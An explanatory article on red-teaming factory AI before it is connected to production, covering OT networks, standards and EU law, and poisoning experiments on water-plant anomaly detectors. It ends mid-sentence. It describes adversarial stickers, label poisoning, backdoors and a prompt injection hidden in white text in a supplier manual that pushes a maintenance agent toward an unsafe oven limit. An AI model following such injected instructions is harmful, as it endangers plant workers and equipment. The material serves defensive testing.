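# Security testing of factory AI before it is connected to production

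## Industrial AI, factory networks and the ways they can be attacked

Security testing of factory AI before it is connected to production means attacking the system, with its owner's permission, before it first exchanges live data or commands with equipment that is making product. Manufacturers use AI to find defects with cameras and to predict when a machine will need repair. Some have begun to connect language-model agents, which can take actions as well as write text, to the networks that run their machines. Errors in these systems can scrap a batch, stop a line or, in bad cases, injure someone. An attacker may be able to cause such errors deliberately, and the damage depends a good deal on where the AI sits in the factory's network and whether it can change anything there.

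### From sensor to business system

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes, as distinct from the information technology used in offices. The basic unit of OT is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the temperature of a curing oven, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, then makes the correction. The loop repeats every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others.

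The controller in a factory is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment in a repeating cycle. Operators monitor and control the plant through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, and a database called a historian stores the readings.

The Purdue model sorts this equipment into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with agencies from six other countries, matches AI uses to these levels roughly as follows.

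| Purdue level | Equipment | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | None of its own; supplies the data that models learn from |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies on the spot |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operator screens for one line or cell | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
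| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production-tracking software | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning and office systems | Language models and agents, often working on data exported from the plant |

Visual inspection has no row of its own, but a camera that checks parts on a line fits best at level 1 or 2 because its result often goes straight to the controller that works a reject gate. Language models are mostly at the top levels for now, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) noted in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that predictive models still dominated industrial use. This layering may not last, because CISA expects vendors to sell devices with built-in AI for engineering and modifying control, which would put AI much closer to the machines.

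Levels matter for security because firewalls usually separate them. NIST recommends rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at level 2 or below. A unidirectional gateway is stricter and lets data through in only one direction. AI complicates this arrangement because a model may need readings from the bottom of the network while running on computers at the top or in a vendor's cloud. CISA prefers that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the system never holds a standing connection into the plant.

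According to NIST, OT equipment typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office IT, and plants often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Older controllers may lack passwords or error logs. A weakness found after connection can therefore be slow and expensive to fix, which is much of the reason to test earlier.

### Reading, advising and writing back

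Two factories can run the same model and face very different risks, depending on what happens to its output.

Read-only AI takes data from the plant and sends nothing back. For example, a model might estimate energy use per product for a monthly report. If its output is wrong, the report will be too. The other risks come from the data and the connection. CISA points out that a central store of operational data can help an attacker plan a more precise attack on the process, and the server that holds it may offer a way into the network.

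With advisory AI, a person decides whether to act on the output. CISA describes a fictional model meant to detect failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance and cut downtime by 25%. The only risk it lists for this model is that staff replace equipment too early. Missing a failure looks more serious, and a saboteur would aim for that error. Technicians can catch bad advice only by checking it against something else, such as a separate vibration sensor or the sound of the machine. They check less if the advice is usually right, and frequent false alarms also make them less attentive.

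Write-back is the ability to send data or commands to the control system. An AI system with write-back can do harm before anyone has approved its actions, and CISA warns that problems may escalate before operators notice them. It advises owners to limit such control where no human is in the loop, and to keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

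A product's label does not always show whether the system is advisory or has write-back. An inspection camera that triggers a reject gate has write-back, even if staff think of it as a quality tool. An advisory system whose operators approve every suggestion with one click is in practice a write-back system with a short delay.

### What an attacker can try

An adversarial input is a digital or physical input chosen to make a trained model give a wrong answer. In the simplest notation, given a model *f* and an input *x*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* that is small enough to escape notice and makes *f*(*x* + *δ*) differ from *f*(*x*). On a factory line, *δ* might be a printed sticker that causes the inspection camera to pass a cracked casting. Vassilev and colleagues separate white-box attackers, who know the model and its training data, from black-box attackers, who can at most submit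 inputs and observe results. A parts supplier has a slow form of black-box access if it learns which castings the customer sent back.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data or labels a model learns from, so that the trained model fails in the way the attacker wants. For example, if a contractor relabels the vibration recordings from the days before a pump failure as "normal", the next version of the maintenance model will tend not to raise an alarm before the next failure. Some poisoning makes a model less accurate overall, and a routine accuracy check would probably expose it. A backdoor is harder to find because a test set will not reveal it unless the set contains a particular pattern chosen by the attacker. The attacker plants this pattern in the training data so that the model learns to give the wrong answer when the pattern appears, then presents it to the live system.

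Prompt injection applies to language models. It does not work on a vibration classifier, which has no prompt. An application typically combines its own trusted instructions and the text it has fetched into one prompt, so the model can follow instructions hidden in the fetched text as if the user had given them. For example, a supplier's equipment manual might contain an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI that reads it to recommend a higher temperature limit for the oven. A maintenance agent that consults the manual may pass the recommendation on.

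Network reachability is the set of devices to which a given machine can open a connection, directly or through another system. Suppose a maintenance server needs only to read from the historian, but an installer left a firewall rule in place that also lets it contact the PLCs. Anyone who takes over that server can then try to send commands to the factory's machines, however good the model is. Reachability also limits what a successful prompt injection can do, because hidden instructions cannot make an agent move a valve it has no network route to.

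A buyer cannot currently settle the first three by asking the vendor for proof of security. Vassilev and colleagues observe that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that some cryptography has, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. Trying the attacks is therefore the main way to find out whether a system resists them.

### Safety is a different property from security

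Factories have a long tradition of safety engineering, but it does not cover all of these risks. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety as the part of it that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. *What Is Functional Safety?*, by the automation equipment maker Omron, illustrates the distinction with an overheating motor. A heat sensor that cuts the motor's power is an example of functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but doesn't count as functional safety, because it does not respond to anything.

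Engineers specify functional safety in numbers. In IEC's example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and it must reduce risk by a factor of 150. If the vessel would otherwise rupture about once in ten years, the valve should reduce that to about once in 1,500 years. IEC sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels. This one falls in level 2, which covers reductions by factors from just over 100 up to 1,000.

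Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. Safety calculations cover parts that wear out and mistakes in design or maintenance, but not deliberate attacks, such as someone falsifying the pressure reading when a vessel is full. For that reason, plants have traditionally kept safety systems physically separate from ordinary control systems, but NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate. A tester would therefore want to find out early whether an AI system can reach the safety system.

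Security and safety can also conflict. Locking a screen after three wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but on a factory control screen it is a hazard if the operator needs that screen to stop a press. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

IEC cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents in which more than 60% of the failures were present before the system entered service, including 44% that were in the specification. The study is small and concerns accidents rather than attacks, so it supports early checking in general but provides little evidence about AI in particular.

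### How red teaming differs from the tests factories already run

The term "red team" comes from Cold War military exercises, in which red stood for the enemy. According to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, cybersecurity adopted the term and AI developers then borrowed it, often to mean only typing prompts at a chatbot until it misbehaves. A factory needs red-teaming in the broader sense of attacking a system, with permission and within agreed limits, to find out how it fails.

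Penetration testing is the practice most similar to red teaming. Cloud Security Alliance's *Penetration Testing vs. Red Teaming* identifies scope as the main difference. Penetration testers simulate attacks on an agreed set of machines, while a red team examines the whole organisation's defences, including its staff and its response to incidents. For example, a penetration tester might report that the server hosting a maintenance model has a weak login. A red team would also test whether false sensor readings could stop the model from raising an alert, and whether the night shift would notice.

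To validate a model's accuracy, the developer sets aside part of the collected data, runs the model on it and counts the errors. This estimates how the model will perform in normal operation, but not how it will perform when someone chooses inputs to mislead it.

An acceptance test checks that new equipment works as specified, first at the supplier's site and again at the plant. IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024) sets out the procedure for the process industries. The parties work through checklists covering items such as start-up, alarms and backup hardware, and enter faults on a "punch list" for correction. The standard includes some network checks but expressly excludes complete network and system security, which it leaves to a separate standard. It also excludes advanced process control, meaning software that optimises a process on top of the basic control loops.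 An AI system that adjusts set points would probably count as advanced process control, so both exclusions could apply to it. Even where the procedure applies, it tests the system against its specification, and few specifications cover attacks such as placing stickers on castings.

Red teaming does not replace the other tests. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, written for CISA, treat it as part of established software testing and evaluation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls it a small part of a larger set of tools, and proposes extending it to the assumptions behind a design, starting when the system is first conceived. In a factory, that might mean asking whether an agent needs write-back at all, which is easier to settle before anyone builds the connection.

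### Putting numbers on an attack

The experiments repeatedly use three measures, which one example can illustrate. An inspection camera checks 1,000 castings, of which 50 are cracked. It flags 60 castings, of which 45 are cracked and 15 are sound, and misses the other five cracked ones.

The false-negative rate is the share of real defects that the system misses, here 5 / 50, or 10%. The F1 score combines two other quantities. Precision is the share of flagged parts that really are defective (45 / 60 = 0.75), and recall is the share of defective parts that the camera flags (45 / 50 = 0.90). F1 is their harmonic mean:

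F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

A perfect F1 score is 1. F1 gives missed cracks and false alarms equal weight, but a maker of brake parts would not. The score also changes with the share of castings that have defects, even if the camera's error rates stay the same. If only five castings in 1,000 had cracks, nearly four in five alarms would be false.

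Now a tester puts a sticker on each of the 45 cracked castings that the camera had caught, and 27 of them pass. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their stated goal, is 27 / 45, or 60%. The camera now misses 32 of the 50 cracked castings, which raises the false-negative rate from 10% to 64% and lowers F1 to about 0.43. Accuracy, the share of all castings classified correctly, falls only from 98% to 95.3% because most castings are sound, so staff who track only accuracy might not notice the problem.

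An attack success rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. If the tester had put stickers on all 50 cracked castings and counted every one that passed, the result would have been 64%, even though five of them would have passed without a sticker. It also matters how many attempts an attacker gets. At a success rate of 5% per attempt, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are rarely independent, because a sticker that fails once will often fail again for the same reason, so the true chance may be much lower.

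## What government guidance, industrial standards and law require

Government agencies advise manufacturers to test AI away from production equipment before connecting it, and European law will soon require testing of some AI that protects people from machines. None of the main documents requires a factory to test its AI systems by attacking them before connecting them. Several recommend tests before connection and list the attacks that AI faces, but don't explicitly recommend testing against those attacks.

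### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies published the guidance behind the Purdue table above. The American agencies were CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency's AI security centre. The others were the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is voluntary and is written for owners of critical infrastructure, who include only some manufacturers.

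In Section 3.3, the agencies recommend that owners start testing on infrastructure reserved for tests, where crude simulations let them make changes quickly. Owners can later move to more realistic systems that are still separate from production, including hardware-in-the-loop setups, in which real controllers run against a simulated physical process. The agencies say an AI system should go into production only after "sufficient testing" elsewhere, and they describe that move as a further stage of testing.

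The owner might first test an AI that adjusts a curing oven's temperature on an ordinary computer, using recorded sensor data. The next step could be a virtual controller, which is software that behaves like the PLC. The agencies note that virtual controllers save time when a test does not need to model physical effects. An oven test does need to model them, because the chamber stays hot long after the burner shuts off, so the owner would then connect the AI to a real PLC and simulate only the oven, before finally testing on the real oven.

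The agencies do not define "sufficient". They suggest no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials, and they do not say who should sign off. Section 3.3 does not mention attacks, and a team could follow all of its advice using only ordinary data. Instead of running their own tests, owners can ask the vendor how it tested the product and which software versions and protocols those tests depended on. That should catch some compatibility problems, but the vendor cannot have tested for problems specific to a plant it has never seen, such as a stray firewall rule.

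CISA and its partners mention AI red teaming only in section 4.1 of their guidance, on monitoring and oversight. They describe an example system that reads plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance. The measures they list for monitoring it include "Offensive Security Assessments/AI Red Teaming", along with dashboards, an audit trail and network controls. They advise owners to carry out these assessments regularly to find vulnerabilities and test the system's resilience.

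An engineer who used section 3.3 as a checklist for a new system would therefore finish without attacking it. The example is also an odd choice, because the system has read-only access and the harm it can do is mostly limited to bad advice. For AI that directly influences control, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, checks against other sensors and points at which a person must step in, but they do not mention red teaming.

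The agencies probably did not mean to discourage earlier attack tests. Their table of risks lists manipulation of an AI system's data, model or software to get around safety measures, with prompt injection as an example. For mitigation, the table refers readers to section 3.3, among others, so the agencies seem to have seen testing before production as a defence against attacks, although section 3.3 does not develop the point. Section 4.1 also recommends validating models in simulation before deployment and adding adversarial inputs and data poisoning to threat models, which are structured lists of what an attacker might try. A careful owner could build an attack test from these recommendations, but an owner in a hurry could easily miss that possibility. When NSA (2025) announced the guidance, it listed six key mitigations, which included testing and monitoring but not red teaming.

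Section 3.4 partly explains the vagueness. CISA and its partners say that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that apply in OT. They refer owners to three documents from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and advise them to judge how far these apply to their own plants. They also recommend setting thresholds at which a plant drops the AI and returns to conventional control. A tester can then check whether the plant switches over when an attack pushes the AI's output past a threshold.

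### Vendors, data flows and old equipment

Much factory AI comes built into purchased equipment, so the tester may not know what the equipment contains. CISA and its partners advise buyers to use the contract to ask for explicit details of the AI features, a list of software components, and the place where the model runs. They also advise buyers to ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and to keep the ability to switch AI features off.

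The agencies want AI vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This goes beyond normal practice in software security, where vendors usually disclose flaws that a patch can fix. A maintenance agent that recommends a dangerous oven temperature after reading a doctored manual may have no bug in the ordinary sense, so without such a clause the vendor might think it has nothing to report. A large carmaker can probably insist on these terms, but a small foundry buying one camera may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

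In section 4.1, the agencies give their fullest advice on pushing data out to the AI system. They say plants should send only the measurements or summaries that the model needs, through one-way transfers and staging areas that keep an audit record. This works well for read-only and advisory AI, but AI with write-back needs some route into the plant, so pushing data out cannot remove the risk. The agencies also advise owners to check that any new connection has approval and passes through the plant's existing entry points, such as a jump host (a hardened computer that all remote users must go through). They list this check alongside tests for delay and compatibility. It is the closest they come to recommending a test of network reachability before connection.

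CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published with four other US government bodies on 29 April, gives more detail on networks but never mentions AI. Under zero trust, no user or device gets access merely because it is on the network, and defenders assume that an attacker may be inside. The guide describes controls that set read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. With these, an engineer could let an AI system change an oven's set point but not its over-temperature alarm. CISA also warns that barriers between networks fail in practice, because people bridge air gaps, misconfigure virtual networks and write overly permissive access rules. A network diagram is therefore weak evidence of what an AI server can reach.

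The guide also contains a practical reason to test AI with simulated attacks before connecting it to production. Active scanning and routine penetration testing put uptime at risk on many older OT systems, and an ordinary scan can knock an old device offline. Once an AI server is exchanging commands with such equipment, the owner may no longer be able to attack the server freely. The owner can do so on a test bench, but the bench will often lack the 20-year-old controller whose reaction to strange commands is the main worry. CISA acknowledges a similar problem with software patches, which should ideally be tested in a separate environment, although this is sometimes unfeasible or too expensive.

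Plants already have a procedure that could include a test. The guide recommends formal management of change, in which engineers, safety staff, operators and maintenance staff review a proposed change before a manager authorises it. Staff should take a full backup immediately before and after any configuration change. Connecting an AI system would normally be such a change, but the guide does not include an attack test in the review.

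### ISA/IEC 62443 and conventional security testing

ISA/IEC 62443 is the main family of security standards for industrial control systems. The International Society of Automation and the IEC publish it in parts, which divide the security work among product suppliers, the integrators who install systems and plant owners.

Part 4-1 of the IEC 62443 standards, from 2018, contains the series' most detailed testing requirements, which apply to suppliers. They must test that a product's security functions work and that its defences stop the threats in its threat model. They must also search for vulnerabilities, for instance by feeding the product malformed data, and run penetration tests. The testers need some independence from the developers. Part 3-3, from 2013, covers complete control systems and has four security levels, ranging from protection against casual or accidental misuse to protection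 against skilled attackers with extensive resources. It requires systems to support checks of their security functions during acceptance tests at the supplier's site and at the plant.

Part 3-2 deals with network reachability. Owners divide a plant into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the connections between them), then assess the risk to each. A new AI server that reads from the historian and writes to a PLC adds at least one conduit, so the owner should assess the risk again.

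All of this applies to the computer that runs the AI, not specifically to the trained model. An inspection camera could pass every test in part 4-1, with strong passwords and signed updates, and still accept a cracked casting that has a sticker on it. A supplier could close this gap by including stickers in its threat model, since it would then have to test its defence against them. But the standard includes no instruction to consider adversarial inputs, data poisoning or prompt injection. The series is also voluntary unless a customer puts it in a contract or a regulator adopts it.

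### ETSI's baseline requirements for AI

The nine agencies recommend TS 104 223, a technical specification from April 2025, among other ETSI documents. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a full European standard numbered EN 304 223, replaced it within days of the guidance. The standard was adopted on 8 December 2025. According to ETSI (2026), it reinforces the specification's principles and sets out 13 of them, from design to disposal.

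The wording of ETSI standards is precise about obligation. "Shall" marks something an organisation must do to conform to the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. Principle 9, on testing, uses both:

| Who | Provision | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test every system they release as part of a security assessment | Shall |
| System operators | Test before deployment, with developers' support | Shall |
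| Both | Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Should |
| Developers | Share their test findings with operators | Should |

A system operator is any organisation responsible for deploying AI in its own infrastructure, so a factory qualifies. If it also trains or adapts the model, it counts as a developer too. The standard states more clearly than any of the other documents that operators have a separate duty to test an AI system before deployment, so a factory that follows it cannot rely solely on the vendor's test report.

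ETSI leaves the content of the test mostly open. Developers and operators must ensure that a system can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, and they probably can't be confident of this without trying some attacks. Threat models should include data poisoning. Prompt injection appears in the introduction but in none of the numbered provisions. The standard also requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that its function needs, which a tester can check quite directly.

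Under the standard, developers should also treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. A vendor that retrains a defect model whenever the factory changes its product might therefore need to repeat the tests several times a year. ETSI says people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so developers must record where they obtained public training data in order to trace problems reported later.

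The standard is of limited use to a factory, partly because it doesn't cover controllers, machine safety or physical processes. It doesn't help a factory decide, for example, whether a test may run while people are near the machine. It is also voluntary. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation as its basis. Under EU law, a product that follows an officially referenced "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Nothing in the catalogue entry suggests that EN 304 223 provides this presumption.

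### The AI Act and its revised dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The main security requirement, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, is that these systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. The general duty is broad enough to cover prompt injection, although the list does not include it.

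Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system, against measures chosen in advance, before selling it or putting it into service. Article 15 does not mention testing, and neither article says that the tests must include attacks. But a provider would have trouble showing resilience without them, and Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, lists completed robustness tests among the ways to demonstrate compliance. The Act expressly requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, but that duty falls on the model's developer, who will usually know nothing about the factory where an agent built on the model is used.

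The provider is normally the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. A factory that builds a high-risk system for its own use is also a provider and would have to do the testing itself.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave providers more time to meet the Act's high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These uses include some worker-management software, such as a program that assigns shifts according to individual behaviour. For AI that is high-risk because of its role in a regulated product, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

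The same regulation took machinery largely out of the AI Act. Only a handful of the Act's provisions still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, and Article 15 is not one of them. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the whole section of the AI Act that contains Articles 9 and 15, so testing before sale and the list of attacks should both carry over. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, points out that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* attributes the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and objects to the gap it leaves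 until the delegated acts apply.

Some factory equipment remains under the AI Act. The European Union removed machinery from the relevant list but left the other products on it, including pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. From August 2028, Article 15 may therefore apply directly to an AI safety component in a high-pressure steriliser, while a similar system on a packing robot falls under the Machinery Regulation.

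Systems that stay under the Act also get a generous grace period. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, provided the design does not change significantly. Factories keep their equipment for so long that a design nobody ever tested by attacking it could still be in use in the 2040s.

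### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines sold or put into service in the EU. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* notes that it also covers software that functions as a safety component. EUROGIP's examples of AI that affects safety include a vision system that detects people and an autonomous anti-collision device.

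Manufacturers will have some security duties from the start, even without the delegated acts. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious third-party attempts that could create a hazard, and connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. The regulation does not specifically mention attacks on trained models. A sticker that hides a worker from a safety camera could well count as a "reasonably foreseeable" attempt, particularly since published experiments have shown such attacks, but a manufacturer could dispute this.

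The manufacturer must assess the machine before selling it. For safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, an independent body must take part. Most inspection and detection models learn during development and then stay fixed, and it is open to argument how far this requirement covers them. Independent assessment does not guarantee that the model will be tested against attacks, since assessors work from the legal requirements and the available standards. EUROGIP reports that no harmonised standards on AI yet exist under the Machinery Regulation. For now, manufacturers may rely on those under the AI Act where they cover the same requirements.

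A factory can acquire these duties by altering a machine, because anyone who makes a "substantial modification", physical or digital, legally becomes the manufacturer. Broadly, this means a change that the original maker did not plan for and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need new protective measures. For example, a plant might add an AI system that runs an old press faster than its maker intended. If the press then needs a new guard, the plant would have to assess the press as a manufacturer would.

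### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, applies to hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. This includes PLCs, networked inspection cameras and maintenance software, whether or not they have a safety role. Manufacturers must supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit the ways an attacker can get in, and test security regularly. For most products, they can assess compliance themselves. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026 and meet the main requirements from 11 December 2027.

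The Act covers much more factory AI than the high-risk rules do, but it treats AI mainly as software. Its requirements do not list adversarial inputs, data poisoning or prompt injection. Security specialists normally use "exploitable vulnerability" to mean a flaw in code or configuration, and it is uncertain whether the term would cover a camera system that can be fooled by stickers. The Act also applies only to products placed on the market, so a factory that writes its own maintenance predictor for internal use has no duty under the Act to test it, even though such a system may have had less outside scrutiny than a commercial one.

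### Which factory AI the European rules reach

The boundary between these laws depends largely on the definition of "safety component", which the European Union changed in 2026. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to an introductory passage, AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or quality control unrelated to safety does not perform a safety function.

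In a European factory, a camera that stops a robot when a person comes near is plainly a safety component, so the Machinery Regulation applies. A camera that rejects castings with surface blemishes is not a safety component, and if the factory bought it, the Cyber Resilience Act is the main law that requires security testing. The same is true of a commercial maintenance predictor that only advises technicians.

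The hardest case is a language-model agent that changes oven temperatures to save energy. Its purpose is optimisation, so it has no safety function in the legal sense. But if a wrong command could start a fire, the agent could still meet the other half of the definition, because its failure would endanger people. That would depend largely on whether an independent cut-off limits the temperature whatever the agent does. The provider determines the intended purpose and has a commercial reason to describe the product as an optimiser. Under these definitions, an AI system with write-back can therefore be subject to lighter rules than a camera that can only stop a machine.

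### Binding rules in the United States

CISA's guidance creates no legal obligations, but some US industries have binding rules on related matters. The closest parallel is a rule from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American power grid. NERC requires operators of the most critical control centres to run an active vulnerability assessment on new equipment before adding it to a production environment. The assessment covers conventional weaknesses, and the rule does not normally apply to factories.

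A 1992 rule from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, covers many chemical plants. Sites that hold listed hazardous chemicals above certain quantities must follow written procedures when they change their processes, and must carry out a safety review before starting up new or significantly modified facilities. Adding an AI system that controls a reactor could trigger both duties. The rule does not mention attacks on software, so a site could complete the review without considering them.

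### Legal force and attack types compared

The table below counts an attack as named if the text's requirements or advice mention it. Network reachability also counts as named if the text restricts which systems can connect or what they can do once connected.

| Text | Binding? | Adversarial inputs | Data poisoning | Prompt injection | Network reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners, guidance on AI in OT | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
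| CISA, zero-trust guide | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Only if a contract or regulator requires it | No | No | No | Yes |
| ETSI, EN 304 223 | No | Yes | Yes | Introduction only | In part, through limits on permissions |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk AI from December 2027 or August 2028, but not directly for machinery | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | No, pending delegated acts | No, pending delegated acts | No | In part, through the rule on connected devices |
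| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, mainly from 11 December 2027 | No | No | No | In part, through limits on ways in |

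## Experiments on poisoned training data

The amount of bad data needed to ruin a factory model depends mainly on the type of model and on whether the labels are wrong. In one set of experiments, contaminating 1% of the training data cut some detectors' scores by more than half but barely affected others. Several of the worst affected had been among the best on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test would have ranked them highly.

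### How bad records get into a training set

Plants have many records of normal operation but few of attacks, so engineers train many process-monitoring models only on the normal records. These models raise an alarm when new readings differ from those records. Any attack or fault in the training records becomes part of what a model treats as normal.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, describe several ways training data can be corrupted without anyone touching the running process. An engineer may forget to label an incident, or may record its start ten minutes late and leave those minutes in the normal archive. Someone may carelessly merge two exports from the historian and lose the marks that separated incidents from normal running. An intruder who gets into the historian can also alter the stored values. Carelessness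 and sabotage can leave similar traces in the data, and plant staff may never learn which occurred.

People often label the training pictures for inspection cameras by hand, which creates another weak point. A contractor can poison the training data by marking cracked castings as sound, without access to the factory's network. Some monitoring models also retrain automatically on recent plant data to keep up with gradual changes in the process. An attacker who controls a single sensor can then feed the model false readings over several rounds of training.

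### Eleven detectors and a contaminated archive

Ozbek and colleagues tested the effect on recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020), the plant logged its sensors and actuators every second for seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. In a typical attack, a false low reading from a level sensor causes the plant to overfill a tank.

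After cleaning, the dataset had 449,919 records, of which 12% came from attacks. For most detectors, the team used 70% of the records for training, 15% to set the alarm threshold and 15% for the final test. The detectors trained only on the normal records in the first portion, about 276,700 of them. The team then contaminated that training data in three ways:

- **Random injection:** they picked attack records at random and added them as if they were normal.
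- **Similarity-targeted injection:** they added the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- **Feature noise:** they added a little random noise to some of the normal records.

The number of records added or altered was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number of clean training records, rounded down. At 1%, this was about 2,767 records, or 46 minutes of readings compared with 77 hours of normal operation. An average SWaT attack lasted about 25 minutes, so leaving two attacks unlabelled would contaminate the archive by slightly more than 1%.

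The team ran every combination of detector, method and budget three times with different random seeds, for a total of 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. The table shows the average results. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unusual.

| Detector | How it judges a new record | Clean F1 | Attack data missed when clean | Largest loss of F1 |
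|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 consecutive records | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density of training data around it, compared with that around its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector (ABOD) | Variation in the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the single record | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
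| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Error after reducing the data to its main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based detector | How rare each reading is on its own | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
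| Cluster-based detector | Distance from eight large groupings of the data | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits separate it from other records | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a centre calculated without the extreme records | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Random injection did the most damage, much of it at the smallest budget, 1%. At that level, the F1 score fell from 0.876 to about 0.398 for LOF, from 0.848 to 0.335 for KNN, from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD and from 0.881 to 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder. The ordinary autoencoder's score declined more gradually, reaching 0.566 at 10%.

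The final test included about 8,200 attack records. LOF missed about 1,100 of them when trained on clean data, and more than 5,700 (over 70%) in at least one condition with contaminated training data.

Similarity-targeted injection was often milder at low budgets but severely degraded LOF, KNN and ABOD at a 10% budget. Feature noise had little effect on any detector. However, the noise's standard deviation was only 15% of the reading's own, so this result is little evidence of how the detectors would handle an intruder who shifts a whole series of readings in one direction.

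### Why the neighbour-based detectors failed

KNN, the simplest case, scores a new record by its distance to the fifth-nearest training record. An attack puts the plant into a state that normal operation rarely produces, so the nearest training records are far away and the score is high. But if the training data already contain five records from the same attack, the fifth-nearest record may be very close, and the score drops to a normal level.

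Very few bad records are enough to cause this error. To save computing time, the team trained KNN, LOF and ABOD on a random subsample of 50,000 records. If they drew it after the contamination, a 1% budget would put about 500 attack records in the subsample, an average of about 14 for each of the 36 attacks. The other 49,500 records would not correct the error, because KNN ignores everything beyond the fifth neighbour.

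LOF uses a ratio instead of a distance:

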